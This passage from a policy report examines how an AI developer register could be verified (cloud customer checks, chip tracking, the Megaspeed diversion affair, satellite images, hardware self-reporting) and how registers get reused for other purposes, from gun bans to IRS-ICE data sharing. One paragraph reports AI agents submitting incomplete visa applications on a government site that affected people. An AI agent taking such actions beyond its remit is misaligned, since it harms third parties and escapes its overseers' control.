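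In January 2024 the US government proposed a rule that would make part of this compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to collect every new customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP address. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

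BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Some of the companies and groups that commented on an earlier outline doubted the whole idea of identity checks, since skilled hackers would know how to get past them. That objection is strong for a hacker renting one server for a week but much weaker for a customer spending over $100 million, because a cloud company has few enough customers of that size to investigate each one thoroughly.

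For an AI register, the proposal's larger weakness is that it exempted American customers from verification, since most developers on New York's list will be American. Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to American customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model.

The rule seems never to have taken effect. In June 2026 Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer announced a bill that would require similar identity checks (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, 2026). Since 19 November 2026, data centre operators abroad have had a separate reason to know their customers, because a new Commerce Department rule can require them to get a licence before they use restricted chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense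 Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

These checks mostly use data that already exists, so their main drawbacks are the loss of privacy and the effort of investigating large customers. They are least informative about developers that own their data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to these developers, but then the company being checked would also be keeping the records.

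### Counting chips, and the Megaspeed affair

Officials could instead track the chips. Few companies design advanced AI chips, so officials could fairly easily get a complete list of what left the factory. Chips are harder to track after that because they change hands. Nvidia, the largest seller, supplies computer makers, which build the chips into systems and sell them to data centres and cloud companies. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey export controls but has very little visibility beyond them, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*.

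He was testifying about Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. In 2024, American officials began investigating whether Megaspeed had passed chips on to China, which US law forbids. In February 2025, Singapore's police opened their own inquiry into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers.

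Nvidia sent staff to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, and they reported no evidence of diversion, though some of the equipment was still in boxes. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* reports that Nvidia's lawyer stopped further sales in June 2025 after Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the staff look inside some of the boxes. The Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company a month earlier.

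The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026. By then newspapers had reported that American intelligence suspected a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China, and Huang had admitted an affair with her. Beijing denies the spying claim. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had done so, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

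Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying when he claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, because some had reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Her full statement is in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. No one has publicly established that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The company says it obeys the law, and it has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips.

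Even if Nvidia's staff counted accurately, their count would prove only that certain machines were in certain rooms on the day of the visit. It wouldn't cover the closed boxes or any site they didn't visit, and a customer could move machines the following week. It also wouldn't show who was using the machines. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without moving them. Nvidia also has little incentive to look hard, since finding a problem means losing a customer worth billions.

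A register of serial numbers would fix some of this without anyone having to count every chip. At roughly $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $4.6 billion buys about 130,000 chips. Suppose 5% of them, or 6,500, are missing. An inspector picks 59 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asks to see those machines. The chance that all 59 are still there is 0.95^59, or about 5%, so she has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 1% were missing, she would need to check about 300. The method works only if she chooses the numbers, the owner has to produce the machines quickly, and she can open any box.

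### The chip-tracking bills

The affair has helped several bills. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to prevent their diversion to countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill along with two other export-control measures. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

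The Senate has separately passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which now needs a vote in the House. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the act would pay people who report illegal exports 10% to 30% of any fine the government collects, and would require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. This seems a sensible way to find undeclared chips, because employees who pack shipments can know about chips that appear on no list.

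*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a way to check where a chip is by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shanghai, which is nearly 4,000 kilometres away. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a busy network can cause the same delay.

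Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that owners could route location signals through other computers or switch them off, that tracking would create new targets for hackers, and that honest companies would bear the cost. Rerouting is less of a problem for tracking based on signal timing than for satellite positioning, because a detour can only add delay, which makes the chip look further away. If a chip stopped answering, officials would at least know which owner to visit. Hoefer's better argument is that knowing where a chip is reveals little about how it is used. A chip in Singapore may be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China.

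Nvidia and other companies had said that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that its smaller cloud customers outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. The announcement settles most of the argument about feasibility, but not how hard it would be for an owner to falsify the software's reports.

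None of this would verify an AI register in New York, because the Chip Security Act covers exported chips and the largest American developers train mostly in the United States.

### Power and satellite images

Satellite images can show a large data centre's substation, cooling units and months of construction. Epoch AI, a small research institute with no legal powers, uses such images and building permits to estimate the capacity of big AI sites, partly from the size and number of their cooling units. A government could therefore do the same at low cost.

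This is the best of the four checks for finding a developer nobody has heard of, because it doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. But it only locates buildings, so officials would still have to ask who uses them. When Epoch AI opened its public database of such sites in November 2025, it estimated that they accounted for about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch had started with the largest American projects, so the share reflects its choice of sites as well as the limits of the method.

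Power readings also help to show whether the chips are working, since a busy chip draws much more than an idle one, but they can't settle a dispute about a threshold. Heim and colleagues note that power doesn't rise in proportion to the computing done, so a meter couldn't reliably separate 35% utilisation from 40%. In the example, once the later reinforcement learning is added, 35% gives a total of 9.3 × 10^25 operations and 40% gives 1.03 × 10^26, which fall on either side of New York's threshold.

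### Chips that report on themselves

The most direct check would be to have the chips keep the record. AI chips already count the instructions they carry out. In the example, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. Each chip could sign its own total and list the chips with which it had exchanged data. An official could then add up the 25,000 totals to get 7.8 × 10^25 operations, and see from the lists that the chips had worked as one cluster, without looking at the model or its training data.

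*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes placing a second, openly documented processor beside the AI chip to monitor its use, with both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND consider features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. They think governments could eventually combine six fairly independent checks, so that a violation could still be detected if one check failed. But they say many of the necessary technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a determined attacker.

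Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a protected area where a customer can run code and prove to an outsider which code ran. Heim and colleagues think developers could use such features to show, for example, that they ran a particular safety test. Software for this was still at the research stage when they wrote.

Reports from the hardware would cover developers that own their chips, whom cloud records cover poorly. They would miss chips bought before the reporting feature existed and chips from makers that don't include it. They would also include failed experiments and repeated work, so somebody would still have to decide which operations belong to which model.

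The main drawback may be commercial, since foreign buyers could see a chip that reports to the US government as a spying device. In July 2025, after members of Congress called for location tracking of chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor". Nvidia said it did not.

### How much checking each list needs

A list of companies is easy to check. New York's will probably have about ten entries, and an official can compare the names and owners with corporate filings in a few days. To find missing companies, she can start with the European Commission's published list of large models, once it has entries, and ask any developer on it that has enough revenue but hasn't filed to explain why. A company with over $500 million in sales is unlikely to go unnoticed. Developers just below the compute threshold are harder to check, and DIGIT would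 need to see their calculations and the cloud bills behind them.

A list of models needs audits because only the developer knows the compute total behind each entry. If ten companies each registered 20 models and each audit took 11 inspector-days, the average for a chemical inspection, auditing them all would take 2,200 inspector-days, or about ten people working for a year. Auditing a random fifth would take two people, and each company would still have to expect a visit.

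Models missing from the register are a bigger problem, especially those that a company uses only internally. Officials could estimate how many are missing by comparing the register with cloud records. If those records showed signs of 50 large training runs and 45 of them were registered, the register would probably hold about 90% of all large runs. The 90% figure would be too high if developers that hide models from the register also keep them off other companies' clouds, which seems likely. Officials would probably find more of these models through reports from employees than through any technical check.

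A list of chips needs the most checking. Sellers and buyers would both have to record every transfer, as countries do with chemicals, and somebody would have to resolve the mismatches. With chemicals, most of the records don't match. Inspectors would need the right to open boxes in Malaysia as well as in Texas. Chips that report their location could mean fewer visits, but only if the chips are newer and their owners cooperate. New York could check its list of companies with one or two staff, but to keep a list of chips accurate it would need the chipmakers, the federal government and the countries where the data centres are.

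## Using a register for purposes it was not made for

Once officials have compiled and checked a list, other offices often want to use it. The American government began issuing Social Security numbers in 1936 to track workers' earnings and calculate their pensions. From 1946 the cards carried a notice that the number was not for identification. In the early 1960s the tax authority adopted the number to match people's returns with reports from their employers and banks, because nearly every worker already had one. In 1972 the government dropped the notice from new cards.

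Secondary use usually happens because a need appears that nobody had in mind when the data were collected, and changing a rule about access costs much less than collecting the information again. The notice on the card stated a purpose, but no law stopped other agencies from using the number.

### Recalls, tax returns and a stalker

Some of these new uses are plainly good. From the 1987 tax year, Congress required parents to give a Social Security number for each child aged five or over whom they claimed as a dependent. The number of dependents on tax returns fell by about seven million in one year. Some of the missing dependents were real children whose parents hadn't yet applied for a number, but many had apparently never existed or had been claimed by both of their divorced parents.

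American states began registering cars in the early 1900s, mainly to identify owners and collect fees, decades before any carmaker recalled a model for a safety defect. Today a carmaker that finds a dangerous fault must write to the registered owner, because its own sales records show only the first buyer. The recall of Takata's airbags, some of which exploded and killed drivers, covered tens of millions of vehicles in the United States, many of which had changed hands several times. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that, even with these letters, owners had brought in only about two thirds of recalled cars. But without the state registers, carmakers would have had little chance of reaching later owners.

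The same registers have also helped criminals. In 1989 an obsessed fan killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private detective got her address from California's motor vehicle office. Many states sold such data, and Wisconsin earned about $8 million a year from it. In 1994 Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which forbids states to disclose drivers' personal details except for listed uses, including recalls, police work, court cases and insurance claims. Congress wrote the law about ninety years after the first registers, when it had a good idea of which uses it wanted to keep.

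### Gun bans and the people who had registered

New York City has required owners to register rifles and shotguns since the late 1960s. In 1991 the city council banned many semi-automatic models. The police then wrote to the 2,340 people registered as owners of semi-automatic long guns. Anyone whose gun was banned had to surrender it, make it inoperable or take it out of the city, and send back a sworn statement of what they had done. In 2013 the police sent about 500 more letters to owners of long guns that could hold more than five rounds.

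Opponents of gun registration had predicted that the register would be used this way. Supporters can reply that an elected council passed the ban and the police were right to enforce it. But the letters went only to people who had obeyed the earlier law by registering.

The other case opponents usually cite is California's treatment of the SKS, a Soviet-designed semi-automatic rifle, though the register mattered less there. A 1989 law restricted versions with a detachable magazine, and owners had until 1992 to register them. The state attorney general's office told owners that the SKS Sporter version was legal, then reversed itself in 1997. The legislature gave those owners until 1 January 2000 to get rid of their rifles, and the state paid $230 for each one they handed in. California did not keep records of ordinary rifle sales at the time, so it could identify few owners beyond those who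 had registered the SKS as an assault weapon. The owners' main grievance was that officials had changed their reading of the law.

### Drug agents and Oregon's prescription records

Oregon's legislature created a prescription monitoring programme in 2009, according to the ACLU's *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. Drug Enforcement Administration*. Pharmacies add about 700,000 records a year, and state law lets police see them only with a court order based on probable cause (good grounds to suspect a crime).

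DEA, the federal drug agency, can normally subpoena records without going to a judge. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), DEA did so in January 2012 to get records of every covered prescription that one doctor had written over about seven months. Oregon refused, a magistrate judge ruled that federal law overrode the state's rule, and Oregon handed over the records. In September DEA sent two more subpoenas, for the records of one patient and two doctors, and Oregon sued.

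Four patients and a doctor joined the case with the ACLU, a civil liberties group, and argued that the Constitution requires a warrant. A district judge agreed in 2014, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him in 2017. It held that the patients and the doctor could not bring the claim because they had no evidence that DEA would ask for their records, so it did not decide whether DEA needs a warrant. It also held that federal law overrides Oregon's court-order rule, because Congress gave DEA the power to demand records without a court order. Oregon may still refuse a subpoena and make DEA ask a judge to enforce it.

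The DEA had asked for the records of a handful of people in drug investigations, which is fairly close to what the database was for. The case matters more for what it shows about a state's ability to promise confidentiality. Oregon's legislature had clearly limited police access, but the DEA got past that limit within a year of its first request. New York's confidentiality rules for AI filings would be similarly weak against a federal agency with its own power to demand records, such as the power in the Defense Production Act.

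### The ban on a federal gun register

In 1986 Congress went further than limiting access and barred the federal government from creating a general gun register. The ban, 18 U.S.C. 926(a), forbids regulations that set up "any system of registration" of guns, gun owners or gun sales. It does not cover the older register of machine guns and silencers, which rests on a separate law.

Gun dealers must record every sale and, if they go out of business, send those records to ATF within 30 days. ATF uses them to trace guns that police recover. By November 2021 it held about 921 million records and had digitised 94% of them, according to *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete* (Schlangen, 2026). ATF processes about seven million more pages a month, so the total has probably passed a billion. The scanned images include buyers' names and addresses and the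 guns' serial numbers.

Gun-rights groups call ATF's records from closed gun shops an illegal register. ATF replies that the law requires it to keep them and that nobody can search them by name. Its director said in 2024 that the agency pays to have the search function removed from its copy of Adobe Acrobat. Since 2011 Congress has also forbidden ATF to spend money on retrieving these records electronically by name or personal identification code. So to trace a gun from one of these shops for police, staff must look through images page by page. NBC News reported in 2022 that a routine trace took two weeks.

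This limit has held fairly well where it matters most to gun owners, since ATF apparently cannot search by name for a list of a person's guns. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that ATF had breached a related limit on pooling dealers' records by keeping some closed dealers' computer records on its own server for years. ATF deleted those records. The limit slows investigations, and undoing it would require little more than a vote in Congress and a change of software.

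Schlangen argues that AI could make the ban pointless. A model trained on sales records, background checks and past traces might infer who owns which guns without anyone building a register. Schlangen doesn't claim that any agency has done this, or test how accurate such guesses would be. The 2011 spending rule would probably cover a model that searched the dealers' records by name, but it is much less clear whether it would cover a guess based on other government data.

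### European limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, contains the best-known purpose limit. An organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. It has to judge compatibility by considering the link between the old and new purposes, how sensitive the data are, and what could happen to the person concerned.

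The rule has two gaps that matter for registers. It covers only data about people, so in an AI register it would protect the names of a company's contacts but not its compute totals. Governments can also pass laws allowing incompatible uses if this is necessary and proportionate for aims such as public security or tax collection. The EU did something similar with Eurodac, a database that has held asylum seekers' fingerprints since 2003 so that governments can work out which country should handle a claim. Since July 2015, police have been able to search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes.

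Germany set a stricter limit on the use of data from its motorway toll for lorries, which began in 2005. The system records where lorries drive, and the toll law forbids any other use of the data, including seizure under other laws. Later that year a lorry driver killed a car-park attendant, and the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, wanted to let police use the toll records. Parliament kept the limit, which is still in force. It probably helped that the law had explicitly ruled out criminal investigation, so politicians had to argue openly for removing the protection. The drawback is that police can't use the records even to find a murderer.

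Judges can also cut back access after lawmakers have widened it. In 2015 the EU required its members to register the people who ultimately own or control companies, to fight money laundering. Authorities, banks and anyone with a legitimate interest could see the data. In 2018 lawmakers gave everybody access to the main details, including the owner's name, nationality, country of residence, and month and year of birth. Journalists at Le Monde and other newspapers used Luxembourg's register to investigate the owners of more than 120,000 companies.

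One company owner in Luxembourg told the courts that publication exposed him and his family to a risk of kidnapping. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access to registers of company owners, ruling that it seriously interfered with privacy and that lawmakers had not limited it to what was strictly necessary. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days. At first this shut out journalists too, although the court had said they could have a legitimate interest in access. A 2024 directive restores their access.

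The ruling is relevant to AI registers that list owners, as New York's does. An EU country that published the names of individual investors in AI companies would have to explain why the public needs to see them.

### The American register of company owners

The United States built its own register of company owners with much tighter access. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, companies report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, which doesn't publish the data. State and local police need a court's authorisation to get it, and anyone who knowingly misuses it can go to prison for up to five years.

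Filing began in January 2024, and FinCEN expected more than 32 million existing companies to report. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, along with American owners. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a state still had to report, probably at most one in a thousand of the original number.

The opponents mostly objected to the paperwork for small firms and to federal power over companies that states had created. Strict access rules addressed neither objection. The case therefore gives drafters little reason to expect that a purpose limit will make a broad register politically safe.

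### Tax records and immigration officers

Few American privacy rules are as strict as the one for tax returns. After Watergate exposed abuses of tax data under President Nixon, Congress used section 6103 of the tax code to bar the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing such data with other agencies except under narrow conditions. Officials who break the rule can go to prison. This protection let the IRS encourage immigrants without legal status to file. The agency gives people who can't get a Social Security number a separate taxpayer number, called an ITIN.

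In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share immigrants' data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Axios' *IRS agrees to share immigrants' data with ICE* (2025), the government argued in a court filing that the law already allowed this for people under criminal investigation. Brookings, a Washington research organisation, says ICE sought data on as many as 7 million taxpayers.

In July the IRS began processing ICE's requests for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and it sent back 47,289 matches, about one for every 27 requests. Section 6103 required ICE to supply an address for each person it asked about. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, in The Straits Times, reports that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postcode. A judge later counted "approximately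 42,695" violations, according to Brookings, which would be about nine in ten of the records shared.

A federal judge in Washington stopped the IRS from sharing data with ICE in November 2025. A judge in Massachusetts also blocked the sharing in February 2026, and courts barred ICE from using the data it had received. The IRS then admitted that it had wrongly given data on thousands of people to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (2026).

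In the same month, an appeals panel in Washington refused to block the agreement in another case, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal*. The courts disagreed less than this suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the panel was not reviewing how the IRS had actually shared the data. On 8 September, another panel of the same court did review this and upheld the November order. The judges warned that officials could face criminal penalties for any further wilful disclosures, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

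In June the Treasury's inspector general had separately questioned whether ICE could keep the data safe, according to ABC News' *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* (2026). TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026) points out that the inspector general examined how the IRS handled ICE's requests and did not assess whether the agreement was legal.

So a strict limit, backed by prison sentences, failed for about seven months. It eventually worked because the law was specific enough for judges to see that the IRS had broken it, and because taxpayers' groups, labour unions and others had the money and the standing to sue. But a court order can't undo the disclosure of 47,000 addresses to another agency. Deleting the records, as Canada did with its long-gun register, is the only protection that a later government can't relax.

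### Whether people stopped filing

Critics of secondary use argue that it makes people less willing to register. Tax filing after the 2025 agreement is one of the few recent chances to test this, and the results so far are at most suggestive.

A community centre in Koreatown, Los Angeles, runs free tax clinics with IRS-certified volunteers. Jordan and Duehren report in *Muchos migrantes en EU temen declarar impuestos, y eso podría causarle problemas* that only 10% of its clients had ITINs in 2026, compared with about a third in earlier years. If the number of other clients stayed the same, the number of ITIN holders fell by about 78%. Some of them may have filed elsewhere to avoid a clinic that works with the IRS.

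A Massachusetts charity saw a smaller change. Its ITIN filings fell by 25% in 2025 to just over 100, and applications for new ITINs fell to 35, a quarter of the previous year's number, according to Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026). But its waiting list began to shrink as soon as President Trump returned to office, about three months before the agreement.

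Fear of data sharing is hard to separate from fear of arrest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a "marked decline" in immigrants' willingness to file taxes, but also that ICE made nearly 20,000 arrests in Washington, Maryland and Virginia between January 2025 and early March 2026, almost five times the number in Biden's last full year. Someone afraid to leave the house may not go to a tax preparer, even if the IRS does not share their data.

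National totals can't settle whether fear kept immigrants from filing tax returns. In early March 2026 the number of returns was almost 2% lower than a year before, and Mark Mazur, a former Treasury official, thought immigrants' fear was a likely reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This year, tax season brings more than just money woes for immigrants* (2026). The gap had closed by the end of the season, when the IRS had processed nearly 139 million returns (Taxpayer Advocate Service, *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress*, 2026), compared with about 138 million the year before (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2025).

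Only about 3.8 million returns a year include an ITIN, less than 3% of all returns. If a quarter of them disappeared, the total would fall by about 0.7%, and ordinary growth in the number of other taxpayers could hide that. If immigrants alone had caused a 2% fall over the whole year, nearly three quarters of ITIN returns would have had to disappear, which seems far too many. Yearly counts of ITIN returns would be much more informative.

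The largest figure in the debate is a forecast by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, made before anyone had filed a return under the new policy. In April 2025 it projected that the ICE-IRS data-sharing agreement would cost more than $313 billion in revenue over ten years, according to Fortune (2025). The loss depends mainly on how many people move to jobs that pay in cash, because employers already withhold tax from many undocumented workers' wages. The Tax Policy Center's *The New ICE-IRS Data Sharing Agreement Has Three Problems* predicts some such movement and suggests that citizens and lawful residents could suffer too. A tax preparer in Milwaukee told a local television station that some immigrants with legal status hesitate to file because they live with relatives who have none.

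ICE says it did not use the shared data to deport anyone. If that is true, filing at these clinics fell because of what people expected to happen.

An older programme gives better evidence of such fears. Between 2008 and 2013 the government introduced Secure Communities, which sent immigration officers the fingerprints that local jails had always taken for criminal checks. Counties joined on different dates, so the economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang could compare those that had joined with those that hadn't yet. They found that Hispanic households headed by citizens became less likely to claim food assistance or subsidised health insurance, even though citizens can't be deported. Claiming these benefits is voluntary, so the study doesn't measure how many people would break a legal duty to file.

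Gun registration is an imperfect example of low compliance with a duty to register. New York State banned new sales of assault weapons in 2013 and required existing owners to register theirs. By 2015 they had registered about 44,000, though a trade association had estimated that the state had up to a million. That estimate may be much too high, and owners who didn't register may have feared a later confiscation, objected to the law on principle, or never heard of it.

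Large AI developers are unlikely to react as these taxpayers and gun owners did, because they are too few and too well known to hide. A developer that worries about who will read its filings is more likely to file on time but disclose less, which a count of filings wouldn't reveal.

### Who may see what AI developers file

New York and the European Union protect AI filings in different ways. The table compares the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act with the EU AI Act, whose Article 78 sets out the duty of confidentiality.

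| | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive confidential filings | Any "governmental entities", at the office's discretion | The Commission and national authorities, and foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Trade secrets | Developers may black them out of published documents, and the office may consider them when it shares reports | Officials must protect them, including source code |
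| Security | The office must limit staff access to reports on internal use of models | Officials must have adequate cybersecurity |
| Limits on collection | None on the registration form | Officials may ask only for data they strictly need to assess risk and do their job |
| Deletion | None | When officials no longer need the data for the purpose for which they got them |

The EU's duty comes closer to a purpose limit, mostly because of the rules on collection and deletion. It is still loose, because officials decide for themselves what they need and the article allows for criminal proceedings and national security.

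In New York, DIGIT may weigh the risk to trade secrets or national security before it passes on an incident report, but the Act doesn't require it to. The report stays exempt from New York's public-records law after DIGIT shares it, but if it goes to a federal agency or another state, the recipient's own records law would also apply. Most such laws have exceptions for trade secrets, but officials there would decide how to apply them.

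The exemption from public-records requests also has a drafting error. It covers critical incident reports and reports on the risks of internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send those risk summaries to the state is in section 1422. A judge would probably overlook the wrong number, though a newspaper that wanted the summaries could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

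The registration statement isn't on the exempt list, so anyone could apparently request a company's full statement, including its list of owners. DIGIT could withhold any of it only under the ordinary exceptions for trade secrets and personal privacy.

From January 2028 DIGIT must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents. With around ten companies on the register, readers will often be able to guess which one had an incident, especially if newspapers have already covered it.

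None of these laws requires developers to hand over model weights, so a thief who broke into a regulator's computers couldn't steal a model there, but he might learn how to steal one. BIS's 2024 draft questionnaire would have collected descriptions of every company's security measures in one place. The Defense Production Act would have restricted publication of the answers, but not their use within the government. New York already requires each large developer to publish how it protects its unreleased weights, with sensitive details blacked out. The developer must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

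DIGIT can also change some of this without new legislation. Section 1429 lets it consider new reporting or publication requirements, including plans for sharing information, if it decides they would help safety and transparency in line with the purpose of the Act. That condition applies only when DIGIT writes new rules.

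## Should an AI register be limited to named purposes?

New York's law doesn't name a purpose for its register, so nobody can say which uses would go beyond it. Governments and researchers have proposed AI registers, or similar lists, for at least seven purposes, and each would need a different record. The table is based partly on existing rules and proposals and partly on judgement about what officials would need.

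| Purpose | Trigger | Fields | Recipient | Timing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing who the developers are | A company above a compute or spending threshold | Names, owners, contacts | One office, which publishes the names | Once, then after any change | Corporate filings |
| Triggering safety duties | A company or model above a compute threshold | Compute totals, model family, date of first use | The office that enforces the duties | Before training or first internal use | Cloud bills, audits of logs |
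| Emergency contact after an incident | A company that runs powerful AI agents | Phone numbers of engineers on duty | Cybersecurity agencies | Same-day updates | Test calls |
| Enforcing chip export rules | Each advanced chip sold | Serial number, buyer, location, user | Export-control officials | Every transfer | Spot checks, timed signals |
| Energy planning | A site above a number of megawatts | Location, expected demand, cooling, backup power | Utilities and grid operators | Years before connection, then yearly | Electricity meters |
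| Research statistics | All companies, or a sample | Compute by use, spending, staff, electricity | A statistics agency | Yearly | Comparison with other data |
| Enforcing a limit or pause on training | Each training run and cluster above a low threshold | Planned and actual compute, chips, site | An inspectorate, perhaps international | Before each run and during it | Chip counts, chip logs, visits |

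### Purposes that can share a record

One form can collect both a list of developers and a list of emergency contacts, since both describe companies. New York's form nearly does this, but under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* the contacts' job is to receive official inquiries about the Act, so a company could name three lawyers. During an incident, officials would need an engineer who can stop a test at any hour. DIGIT could fix this by also asking for that engineer's phone number.

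Officials can sometimes reach an AI developer without a register. Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the government immediately told Anthropic to help whoever its agents had affected. Officials had no federal register to consult. A contact list would be most useful for reaching developers that officials have never dealt with, but a compute threshold may well exclude them.

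A record of companies also suits safety duties fairly well. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends that officials choose developers for review, not individual models. It argues that a system's abilities come from the model, the computing power and the software that connects the model to tools, all working together.

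Energy planning and research statistics both need a list of data centres, and the United States is already building one outside any AI safety law. In March 2026 the federal energy statistics office, the EIA, began voluntary trial surveys with 196 companies (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers*, 2026). On 27 November it proposed a yearly survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 filers (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026).

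商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that US federal regulators have approved a register of electricity customers that use 50 megawatts or more in PJM, the grid for much of the eastern United States. Utilities report the data. An AI register therefore has little reason to take on energy planning as well.

Export enforcement and a limit on training both need a list of chips. A list for export enforcement can leave out chips that stay in the United States, but a list for limiting training would have to include them, because the largest American developers train there.

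Officials could keep these records separate but give each company the same number in all of them, so that they can join the records when a law allows it. The risk, as with Social Security numbers, is that a shared number also makes it easy to join records that nobody meant to join.

### Purposes that conflict

Statistics and enforcement conflict because companies answer a survey more openly if nobody can use the answers against them. EIA announced its data-centre survey after Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked for one. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026) says the information is necessary to hold data-centre companies to account, including for their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs, so the survey had a second purpose before it began.

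Many EIA forms carry a notice that the agency must give company data to other federal agencies that request it for official use. For some surveys, EIA instead promises, under a 2002 law on confidential statistics, to use the answers only for statistics. An official who breaks that promise can go to prison for up to five years. If EIA makes the promise for data centres, the senators will get totals and averages but no evidence against a particular company.

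Public accountability conflicts with model security, because journalists and thieves may want the same information about how a developer protects its weights. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping nearly the whole register confidential, including model size, training compute and the location of hardware. The public could look up only whether a developer had registered a particular model.

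Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, generally prefer publication but would make it compulsory only for information about managing risks. They think the leading American and Chinese companies already know most of the industry's technical figures, so publishing them would reveal little. They would make some details of recent breakthroughs available only to the government.

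Drafters could mostly resolve this disagreement by deciding field by field what to publish. Epoch AI, an outside group, already estimates many compute totals, so publishing them would reveal little. The public does not need the names of the people who can access the weights, so those could stay confidential.

Safety reporting can also conflict with export enforcement. Suppose a developer tells the safety office that someone stole part of a model through servers it had sent to a partner in Malaysia. The office needs full details to warn other developers, but an export-control official reading the same report may ask whether the developer had a licence for those servers. The developer's lawyers will then write the next report much more cautiously.

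### What the registers would cost

A simple formula gives a rough yearly cost:

filers × filings a year × hours per filing × hourly cost + running cost + checking cost

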